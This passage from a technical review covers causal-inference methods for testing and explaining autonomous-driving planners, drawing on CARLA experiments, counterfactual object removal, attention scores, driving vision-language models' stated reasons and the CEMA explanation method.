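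*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a later method, Causal-Fuzzer, which uses a causal graph to keep the tests varied. The method links differences between scenarios to the vehicle's motion commands and to safety violations, then favours tests that activate causal relationships earlier tests did not.

### Interacting variables

The braking formula failed at 30 m/s because speed and delay interact. The distance lost is speed multiplied by delay, so a slower reaction adds more distance at higher speeds. Statisticians call this effect modification. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an analysis leaves out such an interaction.

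Foster and colleagues used two driving systems from CARLA's public leaderboard, TCP and CARLA Garage. Each includes a privileged agent, which gets the road layout and the positions of other road users from the simulator, and a trained agent, which drives from sensor data such as camera images. They took the scenarios supplied with each system for CARLA's simplest town, 300 for TCP and 132 for CARLA Garage, and ran them with two car models and two versions of CARLA, stopping each run at the first infraction. Running every combination once takes 3,456 runs, or about a month on one machine at an average of about 13 minutes per run.

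Foster and colleagues drew a single causal graph from CARLA's documentation and their own knowledge, and used it to test three requirements. One was that the leaderboard applies its penalties correctly. The leaderboard's formula is:

driving score = infraction penalty × share of route completed × (1 − share driven outside the lane)

Each penalty multiplies the score, for example by 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. Completing more of the route raises the score by less if the car spends more time outside its lane, so the two variables interact. When the regression included this interaction, every penalty that Foster and colleagues could estimate matched the published value. When they left it out, the estimates for CARLA Garage's trained agent were 0.482 instead of 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.538 instead of 0.65 for hitting an object, so both tests failed although the software was correct. Leaving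 it out did not affect the estimates for the privileged agents, because they never left their lanes.

Foster and colleagues knew which interaction to include because they already had the formula. Their experiment shows how much harm a missing interaction can do, but not how to find one that isn't already known.

### Changing the car

Another requirement was that an agent should drive equally well in a different car. Foster and colleagues compared the default Lincoln MKZ with a much smaller car, the BMW Isetta. They first used data from both cars in every scenario, then only half the data, with each car driving a different half of the scenarios so that they shared no routes. The table shows how the infraction multiplier changed when the BMW replaced the Lincoln, with negative numbers meaning worse driving.

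| Agent | All scenarios with both cars | Different scenarios for each car |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, trained | −0.111 | −0.115 |
| CARLA Garage, trained | −0.112 | −0.102 |
| TCP, privileged | +0.013 | +0.018 |
| CARLA Garage, privileged | +0.006 | +0.003 |

The trained agents drove worse in the BMW, which they had never driven in training. The estimates for CARLA Garage's privileged agent are too small to distinguish from zero. Half the data gave nearly the same results as the full set, which is encouraging for anyone who has to use existing runs. But Foster and colleagues gave the first half of the scenarios to one car and the second half to the other, instead of assigning them at random. If the BMW's half had contained harder routes, the effect of those routes would have been mistaken for an effect of the car.

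TCP's privileged agent did slightly better in the BMW, which was odd because the agent had not learned to drive in either car. Foster and colleagues looked through the scenarios and found that some runs began with the car already committing an infraction, for example just in front of a red light. This happened less often to the BMW because it is shorter. The choice of car therefore did cause the difference, but not by affecting how the agent drove. A correct estimate of an effect can still lead to a wrong explanation if nobody checks what produced the effect.

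### Hidden variables and instruments

When the records omit the confounding variable, an instrumental variable can help. This is a variable that changes the suspected cause, is unrelated to the confounder, and affects the outcome only through that cause.

Suppose road markings led every driver to add 5 m to their usual following distance. Drivers who always stopped with 10 m to spare would then stop with 15 m to spare on marked roads, so the markings would raise both the initial and final gaps by 5 m. Dividing the change in the final gap by the change in the initial gap gives the true slope, one metre per metre, without measuring reaction delays. If the markings also made drivers more alert, their reaction delays would shorten and the estimated slope would be too high.

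Foster and colleagues applied this to their third requirement, that a newer version of CARLA should not run more slowly. They estimated how much real time each second of simulated time takes. The number of vehicles and pedestrians affects both simulated and real time, but CARLA's logs omit it by default. They used route length as the instrument, since a longer route takes more simulated time and, through that, more real time. To check the estimates, they modified TCP to record the number of vehicles and pedestrians, and worked out the number for CARLA Garage from its code. The table shows real seconds per simulated second in versions 0.9.10.1 and 0.9.11.

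| Agent | Estimated with route length | Adjusted for recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, trained | 4.47 → 6.83 | 4.52 → 6.68 |
| TCP, privileged | 3.89 → 6.31 | 3.84 → 6.18 |
| CARLA Garage, trained | 6.41 → 8.52 | 6.78 → 9.01 |
| CARLA Garage, privileged | 7.75 → 8.38 | 7.16 → 7.81 |

Both methods show that the newer version was slower. The methods gave different verdicts for CARLA Garage's privileged agent because the two versions' confidence intervals overlapped slightly after adjustment for traffic, and this overlap counted as a pass.

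Foster and colleagues report a smaller median error when they ignored the traffic (0.001 seconds) than when they used route length as the instrument (0.31 seconds). They correctly reply that a tester who cannot see the hidden variable cannot know which estimate is closer. But the traffic hardly biased these results, so the method had little to correct. CARLA Garage, for instance, always created 120 other vehicles and at most one pedestrian. A stronger test would use a case like the two cars, where the hidden delay changes the slope from one to zero.

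### The convoy model

In *Causal Models to Support Scenario-Based Testing of ADAS*, Maier, Grabinger and colleagues (2024) built their convoy model for an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS), which supports a driver with tasks such as emergency braking. They argue that engineers need models that computers can process, people can understand, and both can use when data are incomplete. They show how to combine data from different sources into one model, and they then use that model for scenario-based testing.

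The model was mainly meant to help engineers choose which situations to test. Maier's doctoral work accompanied HolmeS³, a research project that ran from October 2020 to December 2023. One of the partners, the software-testing company imbus, describes how a causal model can generate "corner cases", combinations of values that could be dangerous. An engineer might have one vehicle follow another on a straight road and vary the weather, speed and traffic to see whether the emergency brake still works. One corner case can replace several other combinations, which reduces the number of tests, but imbus does not say by how much.

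A tester can use interventions to find which combinations of speed and distance would make the brake assistant fail, but someone explaining a crash also needs abduction. OTH Regensburg, the university where Maier did the research, reports that the dissertation also applied the approach to finding the causes of failures in autonomous vehicles. The two uses can therefore share a method, but success at choosing tests would not show that a model explains individual failures correctly.

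### Writing the equations from physics

Howard and Kunze write the equations themselves instead of learning them. They argue that even when an algorithm can discover a causal graph from data, it is much harder to find the equations for high-level relationships, such as one driver's response to another. Much of what happens on a road follows from mechanics and control theory, which engineers already know.

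Their model represents each vehicle as a chain of modules. The planner sets a target speed and a target lane, with a time for reaching each. A controller compares these targets with the vehicle's current state and sets the motor torque and steering, correcting more strongly the further off target the vehicle is. A standard simplified model of a car, the bicycle model, turns torque and steering into forces. The forces give the acceleration, and from there the equations are those of school physics. For example:

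new velocity = previous velocity + acceleration × length of time step

Other modules calculate air resistance, the distance between each pair of vehicles and collision forces. If a car joins the road, the model gains another set of modules with the same equations. It can also record when each vehicle entered and left, so a later change in traffic does not alter how it represents earlier moments. A convoy model with fixed variables for a leader and a follower cannot represent a third car that merges between them.

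To demonstrate the model, Howard and Kunze took recorded traffic from highD, a set of vehicle tracks from German motorways, and changed one vehicle's actions to produce a crash. In the altered scene, a vehicle merged into a lane after another had started to brake, and they collided. Removing the merge prevented the crash, while removing the braking caused the vehicle that had braked to hit a different one instead. They concluded that, in terms of decisions, the merging driver was more at fault. The crash never took place on the road, so there was no real collision to check the equations against.

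Howard and Kunze still need the planner's equation, which known physics does not supply. For a human driver, that means estimating motives, as their later method with Hawes does. The same problem arises with a neural network that drives from camera images. Engineers can run it as often as they like, but they cannot write down a simple formula for how a parked van affects its braking, so it makes sense to estimate the relationship from runs, as Neurohr did.

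### How far the scenario and the simulator limit a model

Howard and colleagues object that Maier's model covers only one scenario and depends on CARLA. The objection to its narrow scope is fair if the goal is to explain whatever happens on a road. It matters much less for testing, where engineers choose the scenario beforehand and can build a model for it. A small model is also easier to check, because a few dozen runs may cover most of the ways two cars can behave in a convoy.

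Parts of such a model can also be reused. For example, a braking equation from a convoy could serve in a junction model if it includes speed, road surface and anything else that differs there. Howard and Kunze themselves say that Maier's model is somewhat modular. The graph does not carry over, because a junction has crossing paths and rights of way, and someone has to add those variables and decide how they are connected.

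The dependence on CARLA is more serious, because equations learned from a simulator can at best reproduce the simulator, including mistakes like the missing effect of rain. Testing them on new CARLA runs will not reveal such mistakes, since the same code produced both sets of results. Handwritten equations avoid CARLA's errors but may introduce others, because a bicycle model and a simple controller are simplifications too. Either kind of model needs checking against real vehicles.

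The method does not require all the equations to come from CARLA, however, and Maier and colleagues set out to combine data from different sources. In the two-car model, an engineer could replace equations one at a time, using braking distances from a test track and reaction delays from experiments with human drivers. The link between following distance and alertness would be harder to measure, because someone would have to assign following distances to real drivers and then make the car in front brake.

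## Scoring explanations against counterfactual runs

Researchers get explanations of a planner's behaviour from fitted causal models, the attention weights of neural networks, human annotators, and driving models that write their own. They can score any of these explanations in the same way, by working out what it predicts under some change, making the change, and comparing the prediction with what the planner does.

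For example, the explanation "the car slowed because of the van" implies that the planner would choose a higher speed without the van. To test this, a researcher removes the van, reruns the planner on the otherwise identical scene, and checks whether the planned speed rises by more than the noise floor.

This check can contradict common sense. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that stops at a junction to let the ego vehicle pass. Human annotators had labelled a car like this as important to the ego vehicle's driving, but the planner produced exactly the same trajectory with the car there as on an empty road.

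The test cases for a method must be chosen independently of that method. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, wanted to check whether a repair had stopped a planner from reacting to irrelevant objects. One way to test this is to delete those objects and see whether the plan stays the same. However, if the same score is used to choose both the objects the repair masks and the objects the test deletes, the planner is already ignoring everything the test removes. A mask built this way scored a perfect 1.00 on every planner they tried, whether or not it had masked the right objects.

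### Precision and recall in one scene

Suppose a self-driving car is approaching five objects, and an explanation of its planner's output includes three of them. The researcher removes each object in turn and records how much the plan changes.

| Object removed | Change in planned speed | Average shift of planned path | Named in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow van ahead | 5.0 m/s | 0.1 m | Yes |
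| Cyclist | 0.4 m/s | 1.8 m | No |
| Oncoming lorry | 1.8 m/s | 0.2 m | Yes |
| Parked car | 0.6 m/s | 0.5 m | Yes |
| Pedestrian on the pavement | 0.1 m/s | 0.0 m | No |

With noise floors of 2.0 m/s for speed and 1.5 m for the path, the true causes are the van and the cyclist. The explanation names three objects, one of which is a true cause, so precision is 33%. It names one of the two true causes, so recall is 50%.

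Either number is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. An explanation that named all five objects would have 100% recall but only 40% precision, while one that named only the van would have 100% precision but only 50% recall.

### Plan changes and re-driven outcomes

The table shows plan changes, each of which takes one extra run of the planner to measure. They may be a poor guide to what the car would do, since a planner makes a new plan many times a second. If it plans an emergency stop for one 0.05-second step and then drops that plan, the plan change is large, but braking at 8 m/s² for that long slows the car by only 0.4 m/s. An object that keeps the car 0.5 m/s slower never causes a large plan change, but after 20 seconds the car is 10 m further back and may have missed a green light.

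*CriticalScenes* (2026) argues that a trajectory can look reasonable beside a recorded drive but behave differently once the planner has to keep replanning as the scene responds. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checked two planner scores, one based on rolling the plan forward and one based on the trajectory alone, against the results of driving the planners in a simulated world. On most events where the planners' outcomes differed, only the score based on rolling the plan forward agreed with the simulated outcome.

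Re-driving also requires choosing whether to remove an object from the world or only hide it from the planner. If a pedestrian is removed from the world, the car carries on without a collision, but if the pedestrian is only hidden from the planner, the car carries on and hits them. This choice does not affect plan changes for a planner that works from a list of objects, because the plan changes in the same way in both cases.

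In *RiskBench*, Kung, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested ten methods for identifying dangerous road users in CARLA. They scored each method's precision and recall against the correct answer in each scenario's script. They then had a planner drive with every object hidden except those the method had named. These are some of the results for scenarios in which the ego vehicle had to yield.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Drives ending in a collision |
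|---|---|---|---|
| Everything within 10 m | 43.6% | 69.1% | 6.2% |
| Predicted paths that overlap (QCNet) | 40.0% | 56.6% | 10.0% |
| Objects picked at random | 9.5% | 50.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision anticipation from video (DSA) | 54.7% | 19.7% | 0.8% |

DSA missed the danger in about four-fifths of cases and still led to the fewest collisions. Kung and colleagues explain that methods based on predicted paths tend to recognise a danger only when it is close, which leaves the planner too little time, while the video-based methods can detect it earlier. Recall weights every frame equally, but a driver needs the warning most while there is still time to brake. DSA did much worse in scenarios with a static obstacle, with collisions in 38.5% of drives.

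### Attention scores in 80,000 scenes

The attention study by Lusvarghi and Gozalvez is the largest such test among the studies discussed here, and it measures plan changes. Its planner, PlanT 2.0, suits the test because it receives a list of objects from the simulator instead of camera images. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) designed PlanT 2.0 this way so that researchers could easily add, move or delete objects.

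The scenes are snapshots from two CARLA towns, with a separate traffic simulator, SUMO, moving the other road users. For each object within the planner's range, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez calculated a relevance from the effect of removing it:

relevance = max(change in planned speed ÷ 2.0 m/s, average shift of planned path ÷ 1.5 m)

An object is a true cause if its relevance is above 1. In the invented scene, the van has a relevance of 2.5, the cyclist 1.2 and the lorry 0.9.

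The two divisors are noise floors. They are there because PlanT 2.0, the planner, gives slightly different outputs depending on the order in which it receives the objects, even though the order means nothing. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured how much the planned speed and path varied when they changed only the order, and set each floor at the 99th percentile of that variation.

They compared these results with the planner's attention weights. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and every head assigns weights that control how much information flows from each object into each part of the plan. There are several ways to combine the weights into one score per object:

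- Last averages the heads in the final layer.
- Sum adds up the weights from all heads and layers.
- Rollout multiplies the layers together, to follow information through the whole network, and allows for the connections that bypass attention.

To turn the scores into a list of causes, the method ranks the objects by score and finds the first one whose score exceeds the next by more than a chosen ratio. It lists that object and every object ranked above it as causes. If four objects score 10, 9.5, 4 and 3.8, a ratio of 1.1 gives two causes, because the first drop larger than that ratio comes after the second object. If the scores decline gradually, the method may list no causes.

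Last had the lowest precision and recall at every ratio. Rollout was more precise than Sum, but Sum found more of the true causes. The table shows Sum's results at the ratios that gave its best recall (1.1) and its best precision (2.0), so no single ratio achieves both.

| Measure | Straight road, one lane each way | Straight road, several lanes | Intersection, one lane each way | Intersection, several lanes |
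|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one true cause | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two true causes | No such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object named | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects named | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

Sum's recall is close to 50% on every type of road, which is what a method would score if it always found exactly one of two true causes. In one example, two slow vehicles block both lanes and force the ego vehicle to slow down, but Sum identifies only the one in the ego vehicle's lane. In another, at an intersection, Sum identifies a vehicle ahead that is already leaving and misses the one crossing the ego vehicle's path.

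Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this preference for whatever is in front comes from training. PlanT 2.0 learned by imitating a rule-based driver that sets its speed according to the vehicle ahead. On a single-lane road, that vehicle is nearly always the true cause if there is one, which explains the recall of 98.3%. But a vehicle ahead moving at the ego vehicle's speed may have no effect on the plan. Recall is calculated only over scenes with a true cause, while any object named in a scene without one lowers precision. The low precision on straight roads may therefore partly reflect how often no object there affected the plan.

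This may also explain why attention did so well in an earlier test. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first version of the planner and used Sum to interpret it. In the test, a rule-based expert drove in CARLA while seeing only the vehicle with the highest attention score. It kept 96.82% of its usual driving score, compared with 29.13% when it saw only the nearest vehicle. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez correctly object that this is indirect, because it measures the expert's driving and not the effect of an object on PlanT. But the two results are compatible. Sum's low precision hardly affects the expert's score, because seeing an irrelevant vehicle doesn't hurt its driving when no vehicle matters, and Sum usually finds the vehicle when one does.

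### How good is the reference?

The precision and recall figures are only as good as the list of true causes behind them, and that list depends on several choices.

The noise floors are high. The speed floor is 2 m/s, a fifth of the 10 m/s (36 km/h) that Gerstenecker and colleagues describe as regular driving for PlanT 2.0 in one of their scenarios. An object that makes the planner slow from 36 to 30 km/h does not count as a cause, and neither does a cyclist whom the planner gives an extra metre of room. Lowering the floors would add true causes without changing which objects Sum names, so Sum's precision could rise but not fall, while its recall could go either way. In the invented scene, a speed floor of 1.5 m/s would make the lorry a cause and raise both precision and recall to 67%. Some of attention's poor precision may therefore come from how strictly the reference defines a cause.

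Lower floors would also let in more noise. Even with the current floors, the effect of reordering the objects exceeds each floor about 1% of the time. False causes of this kind seem rare in practice, since no single-lane straight scene had more than one cause.

The reference also ignores what the car can physically do. PlanT 2.0 does not receive its own speed as an input, and Gerstenecker and colleagues show it planning to drive at 36 km/h when the car could already be standing still. The planned speed is for about one second ahead, so reaching it from a standstill would mean accelerating at about 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage. Continuing the simulation would show how much a plan change like this affects the car's actual motion.

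Removing one object at a time can miss causes that mask one another, so Lusvarghi and colleagues had earlier tested Autoware's planner by adding each object alone to an empty road. They counted any change, however small, as relevant, which would not work for PlanT 2.0 because it is sensitive to order. Adding each object alone also misses an object that matters only because of another one. For example, when two slow vehicles block both lanes, the one in the neighbouring lane matters because it prevents overtaking, but it would probably have no effect if it were alone on the road.

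Removing one input may also have little effect because another input carries the same information. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) blanked one type of input at a time and repeated routes in CARLA. The driving score fell from 95.30 to 49.74 without the traffic-light input, but only to 94.86 without the list of obstacles. Li and colleagues conclude that the obstacle input is insignificant for the final plan. That may be true of the list, but the obstacles themselves could still affect the plan, because the planner also received camera and lidar data that showed them.

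Finally, the study covers only one planner, and removing an object shows what that planner reacts to, whether or not the reaction makes sense. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that PlanT 2.0 steers around roadworks because of the traffic cones and ignores the large warning sign in front of them. An explanation that names the cones is correct about the planner, even though it reveals a fault. Guo and colleagues tested another planner, SparseDrive, on real recordings and found that objects that could physically affect the drive had, on average, 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as objects that could not. In some frames, though, an irrelevant object changed the plan as much as a real hazard did.

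### Editing a driving model's stated reasons

Some newer driving models write a short text about the scene before they output a trajectory, for example that the car will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing. If that text is a causal explanation, changing it should change the trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with real recordings from the DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV datasets.

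Manalu and colleagues let each model write its text, edited it, and had the model produce a trajectory from the edited text and the same images. One edit deleted the text, and another changed the decision, so that "nudge left" around a stopped truck became "nudge right". Because a model might react to any change of wording, they also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average trajectory shift in metres.

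| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

Removing the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than reversing its meaning did. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Reversing the meaning affected Alpamayo-1.5 more than removing the text did, but rewriting the decision still moved its trajectory only about 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving.

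The comparison with blank cameras makes the effects look smaller than they may be. A model with no images lacks nearly all the input it needs, whereas passing a truck on the other side may take only a metre or so of sideways movement. An average shift of 0.64 m could be most of the movement needed to follow the new text. Testing this requires checking whether the car made the manoeuvre the text described.

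Manalu and colleagues did a version of this check on unedited outputs. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. The measure may explain part of the mismatch, because it is based on where the trajectory ends. On a road that bends left, a car can move right to pass a truck and still finish to the left of where it started.

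They also edited the images to erase the object a model had given as its reason, then ran the model again. The new text never mentioned the missing object, so the models' descriptions depend on what the cameras show. But the new trajectory did not always follow the new text.

### Erasing pedestrians from real images

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether six driving models respond to pedestrians at all in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. They used real images, including 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the ego vehicle's path. For each image, they made one version without the pedestrian and a control version that kept the pedestrian but had night-style lighting.

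Edited photographs need checks that simulated scenes do not. An independent object detector found the pedestrian in all the original images, in 8.5% after the pedestrian was removed and in 89.9% after relighting. Yang and colleagues pasted similar patches onto empty road to test whether the retouching itself affected the models. These patches had 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian.

A response counted as avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least 0.5 m and gave the pedestrian at least 0.5 m more room. The ego vehicle was standing still in most of the recordings, so each scene was also run with the speed input set to 4 and 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian in view came within 1 m of where the pedestrian was about to be. Only 15 of those cases (1.9%) showed avoidance when the pedestrian was visible.

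The false speeds are an obvious weakness, because images from a stationary car contradict a speed input of 8 m/s. But they probably don't explain the result. At the recorded speeds, the avoidance rate was also 1.9% (one case in 53), although a single case is weak evidence. A more serious limitation is that these are plan changes over 2.5 seconds. The car never moved closer to the pedestrian, so nobody knows whether the models would have braked a moment later. A recording can't show this, because it contains no images from the places the car would have reached.

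On a second set of real images, removing the pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as relighting did. Yang and colleagues treat lighting as irrelevant to the correct plan, which makes the relit images a kind of noise floor. This noise floor is demanding because relighting changes every pixel, sometimes hides the pedestrian, and could be a good reason to slow down. A low ratio alone therefore does not show that a model ignores pedestrians. Three of the models planned to go faster in the dark, however, which suggests a fault in how they handle lighting.

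### Explanations that name training experiences

A planner's behaviour also has causes in its training. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simple agent to drive a 232 m loop in CARLA by trial and error. The agent keeps a table with a value for every action in every situation, and updates it after each step. Because Irfan and colleagues logged every update, they could replay the log without chosen experiences and get the exact table that the remaining updates produce. This replay amounts to a matched training run, but it does not show how the agent would have explored if it had really trained without those experiences.

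These explanations show why the agent chose one action over another by naming bad experiences, such as leaving the road. In one case the agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead. The explanation was a single event in training episode 435, when going straight from the same situation had taken the car off the road. Without that event in the log, the agent preferred to go straight.

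The alternative action in each question came from a version of the agent that was trained without any bad experiences, or without the penalties for them, and that later failed. Irfan and colleagues looked for the smallest group of experiences whose removal changed the original agent's choice, then applied three tests.

The first test was whether the agent, without those experiences, would choose the alternative and not some third action. It did so for 46 of 47 decisions, and for 25 of them removing one experience was enough. Since the search had already selected groups whose removal changed the choice, the test only measured which action replaced it. Many choices on the full route were also close to ties, so a small change could alter them.

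The second test, specificity, was whether removing the same number of other bad experiences at random would also change the decision. It never did, but the test was easy to pass because, in a table, an experience in one situation has little effect on distant situations. In a harder comparison, removing ordinary experiences of the alternative action in the same situation changed the decision in 6 of 26 cases, so the bad experiences were not always the only explanation.

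In the last test, Irfan and colleagues let the failing version drive until the decision in question and then handed control to the original agent. It reached the goal in three of nine runs. When they repeated the handover with the explaining experiences removed, it failed in all nine. They excluded a tenth run because it diverged before the handover. In the six runs that failed both times, the decision came one to four steps (at most 0.8 seconds) before the car left the road, which was too late for the original agent to recover.

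## Explaining a vehicle's decision by simulating alternatives

A simulator can produce explanations as well as score them. One way is to run many alternative versions of a scene and identify what the versions that lead to the same decision have in common. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* with CEMA, a method that answers passengers' questions about why a self-driving car acted as it did.

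CEMA uses a theory from psychology about how people choose which cause to mention. When a driver who was texting hits a parked car, people usually blame the texting and not the parked car, although both were necessary for the crash. According to the theory, people imagine similar situations and pick the cause that correlates most strongly with the outcome across them. CEMA does much the same with simulated situations.

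### One lane change and a hundred futures

The car in these experiments runs a planner called IGP2, which predicts where other vehicles are heading and tries out manoeuvres against the predicted traffic. In one scenario, the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane and wants to go straight on at a junction. Vehicle 1 cuts in from the left lane and slows down to turn right. The ego vehicle moves to the left lane, and the passenger asks why. CEMA answers in these steps:

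1. It receives the question as a description of the action and its timing, which the researchers code by hand.
2. It rolls the scene back to a moment before the lane change.
3. It simulates 100 futures from that moment. In each one, it draws a goal and a path for every other vehicle from IGP2's predictions, and the planner decides what the ego vehicle does.
4. It marks each future 1 if the ego vehicle changes lanes and 0 if it does not.
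5. It describes the vehicles in each future with yes-or-no features, such as "decelerates", "slower than the ego vehicle" or "changes right".
6. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the marks from the features, and ranks the features by their weights.
7. To explain the decision by the ego vehicle's own goals, it compares the average rewards in futures with and without the lane change. The rewards cover journey time, smoothness, collisions and reaching the destination.

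IGP2 gives some paths almost no chance, so CEMA adds 0.1 to every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. For three paths, probabilities of 98%, 2% and 0% become 83%, 9% and 8%, so all three paths are likely to appear among 100 futures.

As a hypothetical example of how the regression weights a feature, suppose vehicle 1 slows down in 60 of 100 simulated futures, and the ego vehicle changes lanes in 54 of those 60. In the other 40, vehicle 1 keeps its speed and the ego vehicle changes lanes in four. The odds of a lane change are nine to one when vehicle 1 slows down and one to nine when it doesn't, so slowing down multiplies the odds by 81. If this were the only feature in the regression, its weight would be the natural logarithm of 81, about 4.4. A feature that made no difference would have a weight near zero.

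CEMA fits separate regressions for the periods before and after the lane change begins. Vehicle 1 was faster than the ego vehicle before it cut in and slower afterwards, so a single average over the whole drive could hide both facts. In the experiment, the important features in the first period were vehicle 1's higher speed and its lane change to the right. In the second, they were its lower speed, deceleration and right turn. Among the rewards, journey time differed most. A sentence generator turned these results into answers such as "It will decrease the time to goal" and "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us."

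### Correlation across simulated futures

These correlations can measure causation, depending on what the simulator randomises. The simulator draws vehicle 1's path at random, so if the lane change is more common with one path than another, either the path influenced the ego vehicle or the difference is due to chance. Randomising the path avoids the confounding that affects road data.

But the simulator randomises whole paths, not individual features. IGP2 predicts at most three paths for each vehicle. If vehicle 1 slows down only on the path where it also turns right, the two features occur in the same futures and no regression can separate their effects. Separating them would require a future in which vehicle 1 slows down and then goes straight on.

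Another problem with the feature "slower than the ego vehicle" is that it depends partly on what the ego vehicle does. The ego vehicle has to match vehicle 1's speed if it stays behind, but can keep going faster if it changes lanes. After the lane change begins, vehicle 1's lower relative speed may therefore be partly an effect of the lane change it is supposed to explain.

The comparison of rewards is less reliable, because the planner chooses the ego vehicle's action in response to the traffic. Gyevnar and colleagues model this step on the average treatment effect in randomised trials, where researchers assign the treatment at random. The invented figures below, which give the number of futures and the average journey time, show how much this difference can matter.

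| Vehicle 1 | Ego vehicle changes lanes | Ego vehicle stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 45 futures, 11 s | 5 futures, 15 s |
| Keeps its speed | 5 futures, 10.5 s | 45 futures, 10 s |

When vehicle 1 slows down, changing lanes saves four seconds. But across all futures, the average journey takes 10.95 seconds with a lane change and 10.5 seconds without one. Changing lanes appears to waste time in this comparison because the ego vehicle mostly does it when traffic is already slow.

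When it compares rewards, CEMA reduces this risk by rolling back only to just before the lane change. By then, vehicle 1 has cut in, so less can vary between simulations. It would be safer to compare two simulations in which vehicle 1 follows the same path, forcing the ego vehicle to change lanes in one and to stay in its lane in the other.

CEMA can also miss a cause that never varies. If a parked van blocks the lane in all 100 futures, its presence cannot correlate with anything. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in CEMA's forerunner, XAVI. XAVI turned the record of IGP2's search into a network of conditional probabilities and measured how much each vehicle's path changed the probabilities of the ego vehicle's actions. A vehicle with only one predicted path always scored zero.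 The paper suggests removing each vehicle and planning again, which would be more robust but could take a lot of computing.

### A simulator in place of a causal graph

CEMA needs a program that can continue a scene from any moment. This could be a planner with some randomness, a trained driving policy or a model learned from recorded traffic, as long as it assigns some probability to the alternatives that matter. CEMA does not need a hand-drawn causal graph. Gyevnar and colleagues argue that a structural causal model of traffic would be hard to keep both complete and readable, could become too large to use, and might need recomputing as the scene changed.

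The simulator still contains causal assumptions. Its code determines which vehicles respond to which others, much as the arrows do in a causal graph, but the assumptions are harder to inspect in code.

CEMA also omits a full abduction step. It uses what happened before the rollback to predict where the other vehicles are going, but samples their later behaviour anew. If vehicle 1's driver actually turned right a few seconds after the rollback point, that would be good evidence of what the driver intended all along, but CEMA does not use it when simulating the futures. Its results therefore describe what tends to happen from that moment, which may differ from what would have happened in that particular drive.

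Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, objects that methods like CEMA assume a vehicle pursues a single goal, or the most probable of several. A car may have two goals, such as changing lanes and avoiding a collision, and give up the lane change when another vehicle appears. CEMA can report that braking improved safety and lengthened the journey, but it cannot explain why safety took priority. Instead of a simulator, Montese's alternative uses recorded driving to estimate how likely a car is to reach a desired outcome from each situation, and treats that probability as the strength of the car's intention. A high probability may mean that the car is trying to reach the outcome or only that the outcome is easy to reach, and Montese is working on distinguishing the two.

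### Experts and users as judges

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four scenarios for which IGP2's designers had already written explanations. The scenarios were the lane change, a right turn at a junction, a roundabout entry and a merge into a queue. CEMA's answers agreed with the designers' explanations in all four. Gyevnar and colleagues compared them qualitatively, without measuring precision or recall, and Stefano Albrecht, one of IGP2's designers, is also a co-author of CEMA.

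Agreement with experts shows that a method can recover the intended reason for a decision in a clear case. But a planner may not behave as its designers intended, as when Autoware's planner ignored a car that annotators had labelled as important. Experts' explanations can also be incomplete. XAVI was tested on one of these scenarios ten times in CARLA, with varied starting positions and speeds. The results showed that staying in lane could cause a collision if the two cars started close together. The designers' explanation mentioned only the delay, so a strict comparison would have counted this correct finding as a mistake.

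Gyevnar and colleagues next tested whether CEMA could ignore irrelevant traffic. They added two lanes to the road in the lane-change scenario and increased the number of vehicles to 20, while keeping the ego vehicle's behavior the same. This produced 180 features, and CEMA still ranked the original causes highest. The result is encouraging, but if this test also used 100 futures, the regression had more weights to estimate than futures to learn from. Many sets of weights would then fit equally well, and the ranking would depend partly on how the regression method selected one.

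They also varied the number of simulated futures from 5 to 100, repeating each sample size 50 times. CEMA found the right causes even with few futures, and the weights became clearer as the number grew. To test sensitivity to prediction errors, they made the probabilities of the predicted paths increasingly equal, and the weights hardly changed. But this test only alters how often the simulator draws each path, so it does not show what happens if IGP2 fails to predict the path a driver would really have taken.

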